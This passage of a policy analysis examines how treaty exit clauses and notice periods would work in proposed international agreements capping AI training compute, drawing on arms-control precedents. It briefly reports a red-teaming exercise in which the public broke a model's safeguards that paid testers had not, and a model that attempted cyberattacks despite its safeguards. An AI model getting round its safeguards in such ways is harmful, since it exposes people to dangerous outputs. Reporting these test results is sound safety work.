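A notice period may also have little effect even when the departing state obeys it. The ABM Treaty's six-month notice period delayed American construction in Alaska by only about two months compared with the Pentagon's earlier plan. Huikuri and Shim give more credit to the exit terms of the Paris Agreement, which they think essentially muted the impact of the American withdrawal. That is fair for the first exit, when a new president could rejoin almost at once, but the terms did not mute the impact of the second, which took a year and left Trump with three years in office.

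### Do they change minds?

States sometimes cancel an exit before it takes effect, mostly outside arms control. The United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, but stayed after the members agreed to reforms during the notice period. Decades earlier, it gave notice under the Warsaw Convention to get airlines' liability for accidents raised, and took the notice back once it succeeded. President Joe Biden cancelled a US exit from the WHO in 2021. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) notes that the Gambia and South Africa both took back notices to leave the International Criminal Court. The Gambia had a new president, and a South African court had ruled that the government needed parliament's approval.

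Helfer's 2005 dataset excludes notices that states retracted before the exit took effect, so it understates how often governments use notices to bargain. The closest case in the table to a retracted notice is North Korea's first, which the country suspended one day before its exit was due to take effect, after the United States had agreed to talk.

Japan is the strongest counterexample. It gave the longest notice of any state in the table, but walked out of the London conference that followed. It valued larger ships more than the treaty, and the other powers would not grant it naval equality to keep it in.

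When governments took back their notices of withdrawal, either the departing state had wanted a concession that the others could accept, or someone new had gained power over the decision. A longer notice period makes a deal or a change in who decides more likely, but it does little when a government wants the forbidden weapon itself. The United States wanted missile defences in 2001 and Finland wanted mines in 2025, and neither was seeking concessions in exchange for staying.

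### Does a breach matter more than the clause?

Governments often cite another party's violations when they leave. The United States did so with the INF and Open Skies treaties, and a breach made the INF exit much easier to defend to allies. A breach can also make the exit clause unnecessary in practice, since it gives a government grounds to suspend a two-party treaty without waiting out the notice period.

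The ABM withdrawal shows that a country may leave a treaty even when it doesn't accuse the other side of a breach. The United States had stayed in during the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was violating the treaty with its radar near Krasnoyarsk. It left, without accusing Russia of any violation, because by 2001 the American government valued building the missile defences the treaty prohibited more than keeping the limits on Russia's.

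The wording of the withdrawal clause mattered more in other cases. The Paris Agreement's lock-in period delayed the US exit until shortly before a new president took office. The Mine Ban Convention's wartime rule kept Ukraine legally bound while its neighbours left, although Russia had treated Ukraine far worse than it had treated them. A finding that a member had broken the treaty would not have changed the exit date in either case.

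### Does a rising outsider drive states out?

A treaty becomes less attractive when a rival outside it grows stronger. China was building missiles that the INF Treaty barred the United States from having, and President Donald Trump mentioned this when he announced the US withdrawal. Russia had never joined the mine ban, and its invasion of Ukraine led five members to leave. Similarly, American concern about missiles from countries such as North Korea contributed to the end of the ABM Treaty.

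States also leave treaties over disputes with other members. Japan's quarrel in the 1930s was with the other members of the Washington treaty, and the United States and Russia both belonged to Open Skies.

A country outside a treaty developing the weapons it restricts is not enough to make members leave. No member left the 1963 partial test ban when China tested a nuclear weapon the next year, because the treaty still let the United States and the Soviet Union develop new warheads by testing underground. The INF Treaty had no similar exception for land-based missiles, and many American officials wanted to base missiles on land.

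## Exit terms in draft agreements to limit AI

As of December 2026, no treaty capped AI development, but researchers had drafted several, and three of the drafts include terms for withdrawal. The three drafts differ on how much notice a state should give, what it should have to hand over before leaving, and how the parties could lift the limit once they no longer needed it.

### What exists in December 2026

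The first binding international treaty on AI is a convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. The convention requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit how powerful an AI system may be. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the United States, Britain and Japan among the signatories, but not China. The database lists one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026.

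The convention is not yet in force. Eunews reports that it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and would take effect about three months later. The European Union is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

Article 35 of the convention lets a party withdraw at any time, without giving a reason. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. Such loose terms do little harm in a treaty on standards of conduct, because a state that left would gain no advantage that the others had to match.

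The United States and China have discussed limits on AI but have not published any. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that President Donald Trump, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks mentioned it. Either government could drop such an understanding without notice, and the other might not find out for some time.

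A company has come closer to a pause than any government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Anthropic made no commitment to any other party and can end the delay at any time. The 1958 pause in nuclear testing also rested on unilateral declarations, but all three nuclear powers stopped testing.

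### Three proposals compared

All three proposals limit the computation that a developer may use to train an AI model, which is the process of using large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal settings. Before training, nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be, but developers can estimate how much computation the training will use. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

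*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratified it. Its exit clause closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, but requires six months' notice instead of three. The departing state would send its statement of extraordinary events to the UN Secretary-General, not to the other parties or the Security Council.

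Two years later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI is an American organisation that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. The draft kept the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly below what developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. It added restrictions on research, because better algorithms let a developer get more from the same computation. It would also require monitoring of every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares this threshold to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory.

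In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asked how a hypothetical agreement to limit training computation should end if its parties were China and the members of NATO. He recommended a fixed term of five years but did not draft a full treaty.

| Term | 2023 draft | 2025 draft | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Not stated | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
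| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | The same | Extraordinary events |
| Statement of reasons | Required | Not required | Not specified |
| Notice period | Six months | Twelve months | Four months |
| AI chips | No rule | State must remove or disable large clusters before leaving | No rule |
| Position after exit | No rule | Others may still use sanctions and, as a last resort, force | No rule |
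| Who can raise the limit | A new international agency | The United States and China, by consensus | The parties, under conditions they agree on later |

Finke chose four months based on how quickly a state outside the agreement could build a large data centre. Scher and colleagues wanted a longer period to leave time for dismantling the departing state's AI hardware.

Other proposals cover exit less thoroughly. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, proposed a treaty in 2025 under which national AI safety institutes would audit the most powerful models and could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. Its announcement includes no withdrawal terms. Finke says this neglect is natural because the first authors in a new field concentrated on the restrictions. He also thinks the lack of an agreed way out could discourage governments from negotiating.

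### Leaving without the chips

Under the 2025 draft, a state that wanted to leave would give notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's monitoring agency. For the next twelve months it would have to help the agency and the leading members certify that it could not build dangerous AI after it left. It would have to move its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips out of the country, or make them permanently unusable. The monitoring threshold is low enough to cover every supercomputer, so the state would also lose hardware it had used lawfully as a member.

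The state would still be subject to what the draft calls Protective Actions. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks), any member could act to stop it. Members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb the facilities. They could not annex territory or try to overthrow a government, and would have to stop once the threat ended. The other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

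None of the agreements in the earlier cases has exit terms as strict as these. North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the European Union's later proposal to freeze a departing state's nuclear equipment was not adopted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no comparable historical withdrawal terms.

Scher and colleagues cite a weak precedent for acting against a former member, the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006. The Council acted under the United Nations Charter, which bound North Korea whether or not it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it did not authorise force. The 2025 draft, by contrast, would let a single government decide to attack. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, but many governments reject the idea that it covers an attack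 on a threat that is still developing. Their agreement could not override the Charter, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty.

Another weakness of the draft would appear only if one of its two leading members wanted to leave. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could act only by consensus. If the United States gave notice and then refused to give up its chips, it would still sit on the Council during the notice period. It could veto a finding that it had broken the agreement or a short-notice inspection of its own data centres, because both need consensus and the draft does not make a member abstain in its own case.

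China, like any member, could take a Protective Action without the Council's permission, but its strongest option would be to attack a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. The duty to surrender chips would therefore work best against smaller states, which could not lead in AI without foreign chips anyway.

Scher and colleagues mention three measures that could make the duty easier to enforce against a great power, though the draft includes none of them. The two governments could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. They could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Or they could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the hardware if a member left.

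Shut-off switches would remove the need for an attack, but a government could also use them against a rival that had not left, for example during a crisis over Taiwan. A flaw in the switches might also let a third party use them. A government worried about either possibility would have good reason to refuse the switches, and Finke plans for the case where none exist. He expects great powers to keep to an agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

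None of the three proposals addresses suspension. A party could accuse another of a serious breach, such as a secret training run above the limit, and stop complying at once, as the United States and Russia did with the INF Treaty. Unless the agreement restricted suspension, the notice period, whether four months or twelve, would make little difference.

### Who can lift the limit

An agreement can also end because it has achieved its purpose. If developers learn to build powerful AI safely, a limit that nobody could remove would deny people the benefits. Finke examined eight earlier agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified a test for when it had achieved its purpose.

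In the 2025 draft, the limit stays unless both the United States and China agree to raise it. The monitoring agency can propose a new figure, but either government can veto it. Scher and colleagues consider the veto an advantage because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limit. The veto also lets each government hold the other back. If China were behind in AI when researchers solved the safety problems, it might refuse to lift a limit that kept the United States from using its lead. The United States could then accept the refusal, or withdraw and lose its chips.

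The same veto can leave the limit too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a developer with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could train a model that would have needed about 240 times as much computation five years earlier. The research restrictions are meant to slow this progress, but they might not stop it. In an emergency, the head of the monitoring agency could lower the limit at once, but the lower limit would last only 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep it.

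An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shared power more widely. It was published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its 15-member council could change the limits by majority vote. With a quorum of ten, six votes could be enough to raise the limit over American and Chinese objections. Any party could still block an amendment to the main text, including its ban on superintelligence. The later version gave control to the two countries with the most advanced AI, which makes it easier to imagine them signing but also lets either one block any change.

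Miotti's draft would let an agency lift the limit once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency did not yet exist, and governments would promise to negotiate its creation. It would both research how to control such systems and judge whether that research had succeeded. Miotti did not define compelling evidence or specify how the agency would vote, so governments would have to settle these questions after joining.

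Under Finke's fixed term, disagreement could end the limit instead of keeping it in place. A new organisation would spend the five years working out conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. As with New START, a government that wanted the limit to end would only have to refuse an extension. Finke suggests that the consent of selected parties might be enough to extend the agreement, but it could hardly continue without the United States or China.

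Neither continuing a limit by default nor letting it expire is safe in all circumstances. Scher and colleagues think ending a limit too early could lead to extinction, while ending it too late would only delay benefits. If so, keeping the limit makes sense. But a fixed term is easier for a doubtful government to accept, so it may sign a five-year limit when it would refuse a permanent one.

### Finke's relaxation conditions

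A relaxation condition is a test that raises the limit when the parties meet it. Finke imagines a series of gradual increases. He uses "termination condition" only for a test that ends the agreement.

He judges possible tests by four criteria. The first is accuracy, or whether a test is met only when the risks have fallen. AI companies would have money at stake and might satisfy a test's wording without making their systems safe, while others might try to keep the limit after it had become unnecessary. A good test would withstand both pressures. The other criteria are verifiability (whether everyone can tell that the test has been met), sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves each state) and precedent (whether similar terms have worked before).

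Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on his assumption that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that fearful would tolerate more intrusion and less familiar methods. He also assumes that they expect large economic gains from AI, so recognising when to relax the limit matters more.

| Basis for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
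|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

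Some of these ratings look too high. A record without serious incidents gets a medium score for accuracy, although Finke himself doubts that safe use of limited AI would show that more powerful AI was safe. Its high score for verifiability is also doubtful, because people may disagree about whether the AI, its user or its maker caused an accident. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

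A global AI project would reduce the competition that now pushes companies to move quickly. But governments would have to create an organisation that might become more powerful than they are. And if the limit could be lifted only once a particular country took part, that country could keep it in place by staying out.

Finke uses "preparedness" to mean everything that reduces the danger, from research on AI safety to plans for mass unemployment. He suggests governments could appoint a council of experts to judge it. Governments might reject the council's estimate of the overall probability of a catastrophe, because they differ in how much risk they will accept and which risks worry them most. They could instead ask the council whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, such as proving mathematically that a system will obey certain safety rules.

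One of Finke's examples shows how easily a specific test can mislead. Researchers paid testers to try to make an AI system produce harmful answers in ten test cases. The testers spent about 3,000 hours, and none succeeded in all ten. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If an agreement had used the first result as its test for raising a limit, the parties would have raised it just before learning that the system was unsafe.

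The preparedness test that scores high on accuracy has therefore not been written yet. Finke does not recommend any of his examples and thinks none would be enough alone, so he would leave the choice until later. His model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties first agreed to do research and adopted binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI is moving much faster than ozone loss did, he would impose the limit immediately and postpone only the conditions for relaxing it.

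Finke would include an exit clause mainly because a state outside the agreement might catch up. If no such state existed, he would leave the clause out, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty had an exit clause, and Japan used it. The treaty is better evidence for barring withdrawal for a set period than for omitting an exit clause.

### Would a great power sign this?

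The 2025 draft would require the United States to give up its lead in AI and accept Chinese approval of its larger training runs. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks, and concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They argue that leaders who came to believe in even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would consider the agreement well worth its drawbacks. Members could keep running existing AI models, and states that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips.

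This answer may be enough for most countries, which must import their chips anyway, but it is less convincing for the two that matter most. The Senate might have rejected the 1963 test ban without its exit clause, which let a state leave with all its weapons. A treaty that required the United States to disable its data centres before leaving would need the same two-thirds majority. Fear of extinction might produce that majority, but senators who were less certain of the danger would examine the exit terms closely.

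The draft also may not offer any real right to leave. A departing state would lose its chips and its say in the agreement, and others could still attack it for doing what the agreement forbids. It would gain little beyond freedom from routine inspections and from the limits on small projects that nobody considered dangerous. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have no use for such a right and would do better to cheat or to suspend the agreement.

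Scher and colleagues would accept much of this description. They want barriers to withdrawal because one departure could start a race, and a single superintelligence anywhere could endanger everyone. States have also accepted duties that last after they leave a treaty, as Italy did under the Energy Charter Treaty. The procedure could also protect a state that left for a reason other than building superintelligence, such as resentment of foreign inspectors. By verifiably disabling its chips, the state could show that it was not building superintelligence, so others would have less reason to attack it than they might have if Iran left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a state would have a real but narrow right to withdraw, and using it would be expensive.

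### A plan for ending the halt

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt in MIRI's draft, although critics who favour continuing AI development under tight control object that the draft has no plan for ending it. They suggest waiting until the field of alignment has a record of success over several years and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the technology. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

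These conditions, however, are in the commentary, not the agreement. The draft requires a review conference every three years but gives it no power to raise the limit. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues outline six stages of cooperation. The fifth is to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth is to put the solutions into practice, but they give no detail on how governments would move from one to the other.

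They could reply that it would be foolish to set the test now, because future governments will know more about AI, and two countries that trusted each other enough to halt it could probably agree on when to resume. But a government deciding whether to join would want to know what would have to happen before the halt could end. Without at least a provisional test, each side could keep finding reasons not to end it.

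The critics also worry that the halt would delay the research needed to end it. Safety researchers learn a lot by experimenting on powerful models, and a ban on training them would leave researchers with weaker ones. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the limit, but both governments would have to tolerate each one. Scher and colleagues think relying on more powerful AI to solve the safety problems would be a gamble, because those systems might be unsafe too. They argue that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough, and that governments should prepare for one lasting decades.

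Finke proposes a survey as a modest first step toward the missing test. It would ask AI experts in the United States and China which risks matter most and which methods of reducing them look promising. He expects the answers to contradict one another for now, but hopes they will reveal some unexpected agreement between the two countries. He would also like AI companies to draw up conditions that governments could use, based on the companies' existing rules for when a model is safe to release.

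## How notice periods compare with the speed of AI development

The draft AI agreements would require four, six or twelve months' notice of withdrawal. Whether any of these is long enough depends on how quickly states could resume training models above the limit. As with Japan's battleships, notice delays a departing state only if it is longer than the time that state needs to resume. It protects the other states only if it is also long compared with the time they need. If the departing state is ready on the day it leaves and the others need two years, twelve months' notice still leaves them a year behind.

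### Where the four months came from

Finke proposed a notice period of four months, based on how quickly a large data centre could be built. He wanted members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement that had been well behind. In his scenario, that state had acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and was starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a large data centre had taken about four months, while the fastest plan for a site drawing a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, would take twelve. Finke chose the shorter figure because he assumed that members could not reliably predict or prevent the outsider's expansion. Four months is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's data.

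This reasoning sets an upper limit on the notice period, because a member that had to wait longer might fall behind the outsider. Four months might still be too short if a member left to get ahead of its partners, so a government that fears its partners wants a long notice period.

The four-month record appears to belong to Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in a former factory in Memphis in 2024. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) give its construction time as 122 days. The twelve-month plan was for Colossus 2, which is also in Memphis and is now the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, traces its construction in the timeline *Colossus 2*, using satellite images and company filings.

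| Date | Time since land clearing began | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | None | None |
| 19 October 2025 | 7½ months | 239 megawatts |
| 6 April 2026 | 13 months | 490 megawatts |
| 15 June 2026 | 15½ months | 946 megawatts |

A site's total power is typically about 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Colossus 2's total power therefore passed one gigawatt between 13 and 15½ months after work began, slightly later than planned. Other large American sites needed, or were expected to need, up to 3.6 years.

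A departing state could start using a site before it reached a full gigawatt. The first part of Colossus 2 was running after seven and a half months, with nearly three times the computing capacity of Colossus 1 at launch. A low limit would also be easy to exceed. Two of the drafts set the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which, by a rough calculation, about a thousand H100 chips could perform in a month. But a state would gain little by exceeding the limit slightly, and a model well ahead of the others would need far more computation. The time it takes to build a large site is therefore the better guide to how soon a state starting from nothing could pull ahead.

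### The American lead

Finke also assumed that the United States was about seven months ahead of China. This matches Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Finke used the figure to rank his criteria for lifting a limit, but it also affects how much notice the leading country can safely give.

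Estimates have varied since then. In spring 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished above Anthropic's previous flagship model in a public ranking of text answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

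Tests of hacking ability gave a different result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, reports an exercise in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

By September, Western experts generally put the U.S. lead at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes the researcher Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". Six months is a reasonable update to Finke's estimate of seven, though the size of the lead depends on the task.

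Suppose the United States made no progress during its notice period while a rival six months behind continued at its old pace. The United States would still be two months ahead after four months' notice, but six months behind after twelve. A leading country that worried about cheating would therefore resist a long notice period, even though it would protect that country if its partner left openly. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

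### Calculating the head start

As an illustration, let *N* be the notice period, *L* the departing state's resumption time, *s* the time it has prepared in secret before giving notice, and *R* the time the others need to match it after receiving the notice, all in months. Assume that the agreement lets everyone prepare during the notice period and that the others start at once.

The departing state will be ready *L* − *s* months after giving notice, but it may not resume before month *N*. It therefore resumes in whichever month is later. The others match it in month *R*, so its head start is

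*R* − max(*N*, *L* − *s*)

where "max" means the larger of the two values. A result of zero or less means that there is no head start. The table assumes that both sides need twelve months, close to the original plan for Colossus 2.

| Notice period (*N*) | Secret preparation (*s*) | Departing state resumes | Others match it | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
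| 4 months | 8 months | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |

The length of notice matters here only if the departing state prepares in secret, because construction otherwise delays it anyway. If it has prepared secretly for eight months, it gets an eight-month head start with four months' notice and no head start with twelve.

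A state's head start cannot exceed *R* − *N*, the time the others need to respond minus the notice period, however long it prepares in secret. Negotiators therefore don't need to guess how much a partner might hide if they know how quickly the others could respond. If the others needed 15 months, about what Colossus 2 took, a four-month notice period could leave a head start of up to 11 months, and a 12-month period could leave up to three.

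A state could hide the purpose of eight months of construction, even though satellites can see the cooling equipment that large data centres need. Under a cap on training, it could openly build a data centre to run existing models and later use it to train new ones. It could also store chips and generators, much as the Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests while its diplomats were still negotiating.

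The other parties also have to be free to prepare during the notice period. If the agreement banned all preparation until it ended, the departing state in the example would resume four months after its exit and the others twelve months after it. That head start would be eight months however long the notice period was. Banning only the departing state from preparing would work better, but a government that had already broken the rules for eight months might keep breaking them.

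In an agreement with many members, one state's exit would not free the rest. If the others took two months to decide to leave too, and then had to give the same twelve months' notice, they would remain bound for two months after the first state left. The Washington Naval Treaty avoided this delay by providing that one power's notice would end it for all five. An AI agreement could do the same, but one departure would then remove the limit for every member.

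### Keeping the data centres or taking them apart

The example assumes that everyone has to build new data centres, which would be true only if the agreement had made members dismantle their existing ones. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres, most of them in the United States, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. Under a cap on training, their owners could keep using them to run existing models. Switching a working site to a large training run would probably take weeks at most, and an idle site in good repair might not take much longer.

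If every party kept such sites, *L* and *R* would both be close to zero, and so would any head start. The other parties would have little to fear from an open departure, even under a treaty with no notice period. Secret cheating would worry them more, since a state could begin a forbidden training run at once and inspectors would have to notice it within days or weeks. The limit could also collapse very quickly, because the other parties could all resume as soon as one left. A notice period would then mainly give governments time to talk.

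This result also depends on the parties having similar amounts of hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If the United States left with its data centres intact, China could start training at once, but not on the same scale. If China needed a year to build enough capacity, then with *L* at zero and *R* at twelve, four months' notice would again leave a head start of eight months, this time without any secret preparation.

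Members could instead remove the chips and keep the buildings. Epoch AI assumes that a new data centre normally takes about 150 days to go from a finished roof to first operation, which covers fitting out the interior and installing and connecting the racks of chips. If the power and cooling were still in place and the chips were in storage, *L* and *R* would both be about five months. Finke's four-month notice period would then leave a head start of one month at most.

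Full dismantling would lengthen both times to more than a year, and longer still if the parties had destroyed their chips and had to wait for factories to make new ones. Twelve months' notice might then be too short. But an exit would not lead to an immediate race, because nobody could resume for a long time. If only the departing state had to give up its chips, as in the 2025 draft, the others could resume first.

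### How a cap on computation loosens

A cap also weakens as algorithms improve, even if everyone obeys it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then fitted the equation

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the computation used to train it and *b* stands for the quality of its algorithms. The number *k* measures how much more computation helps. To estimate it, they compared larger and smaller models within three families that Meta had trained, each with a single method, which gave an average of 0.168.

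Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six. After *t* months at that rate, the same amount of computation achieves what would have taken 6<sup>*t*/12</sup> times as much at the start.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
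|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (illustrative) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Threefold (cited by Scher and colleagues) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| Sixfold (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| Twentyfold (highest of the three model families) | 2.1 times | 4.5 times | 20 times |

At the sixfold rate, a lawful training run at the end of a twelve-month notice period would be worth six times as much as one at the start. Over Finke's five-year term, the factor would be nearly 7,800, compared with about 240 at the threefold rate. These figures are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give an annual range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, mainly because the three model families gave different values of *k*.

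They also estimate that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if developers used no more computation than before, compared with 0.55 units for the leading models in practice. A cap that froze computation would therefore slow progress by a little less than half. Finke accepts this and says such a limit would not pause AI development even if it were lower than what developers commonly use.

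At the sixfold rate, members would have to divide the limit by six every year to hold capability steady. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would fall to 10<sup>22</sup> after about two and a half years. Under the 2025 draft, inspectors would not monitor training runs smaller than that, so they would have to watch many more developers as the limit fell.

Algorithms might also improve more slowly under a cap than these figures suggest, because the figures come from years when companies could test new ideas in very large training runs, which a cap would forbid. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to tell whether algorithms improve faster at larger scales. If they do, a low cap would slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective.

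### What a research ban would change

The research ban in the 2025 draft could slow this loosening. If it reduced the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold, a limit would take about two and a half years to loosen as much as it otherwise would in one. A complete halt to research on algorithms would prevent the loosening. Members would also lose some of their skills during a long ban, which would lengthen *L* and *R*.

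A research ban would be much harder to check than a limit on chips. Large data centres need buildings, electricity and cooling, but a few researchers with a modest number of chips can work on algorithms almost anywhere. Scher and colleagues would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. These might expose a large programme, since many people would know about it, but a small one could escape notice for a long time.

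The ban would also increase the reward for cheating. Without a ban, companies publish some of their ideas and copy some of each other's, so an advance in one country often spreads. If one state secretly continued its research for a year at the sixfold rate while everyone else stopped, its chips would do six times as much as the same number elsewhere. The others could rebuild their data centres during the notice period and still be behind, because they would not know the new methods. A research ban would therefore make a cap last longer if members obeyed it, but it would make a twelve-month notice period less reliable if one cheated.

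### Would a pause end with a jump?

A common argument against pausing AI is that chips and ideas would pile up during the pause, and developers could use them all at once when it ended. Safety researchers and governments would then face a sudden jump in capability, rather than a series of gradually improving models they could learn from.

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued through a two-year pause, the largest site would end up with about 11 times as much capacity. If algorithms also improved sixfold a year, each operation would achieve as much as 36 did before the pause. The first large training run after the pause could therefore be equivalent to one using nearly 400 times as much computation as the last run before it.

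This calculation assumes the worst case, in which a pause does nothing to slow either trend. Even then, the most powerful models would arrive no earlier than without the pause. The world would lose its experience with the models in between, but would gain two years to work on safety and prepare for the consequences. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much researchers can learn without building more powerful models.

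Chips would probably accumulate more slowly under a treaty than they do now. Epoch AI put the typical cost of a data centre in 2025 at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and few companies would spend that much on equipment they could not use. But if the treaty capped only training, companies could still earn money by running existing models, so they would have a reason to keep building. Ideas would also accumulate more slowly under a research ban if members obeyed it.

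Governments could also raise the limit gradually, as Finke proposes. If they doubled it every three months, it would take two and a half years to rise a thousandfold, and they could stop if a new model turned out to be dangerous. Better algorithms would make the same amount of computation about 1.6 times as effective over three months, so each doubling would have the effect of roughly a threefold rise.

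Raising the limit gradually works only if the parties do it together. If one withdraws or the agreement expires, its members can go straight to the largest training run they can manage. Finke notes that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing. Members might then have to restrict the preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The argument that a cap leads to a sudden jump when it ends is therefore strongest against a fixed-term cap that does not restrict chips or research. It is weaker against an agreement that restricts both, but that agreement would require more of the governments that signed it.

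### Models that nobody can recall

A state that left an agreement capping AI could rejoin, as the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, and stop its large training runs the same day. But any model it had trained in the meantime would still exist. If a developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), people around the world could have copies.

Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best models with published weights were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A state with an eight-month head start could therefore train a model above the limit and see a developer publish a comparable one before the state returned to the treaty. Publication matters because a company can improve the safeguards on a model it runs itself but cannot change copies on other people's computers. Moonshot, for example, planned to publish the weights of Kimi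 K3 within two weeks of the model's release, and the British and American testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

An agreement could require a state that rejoins to delete any models it trained outside the limit. Inspectors could watch it erase the copies it declared, but they would struggle to prove that no others existed. Models are harder to account for than the missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated, because someone can copy a model's files onto ordinary storage drives.

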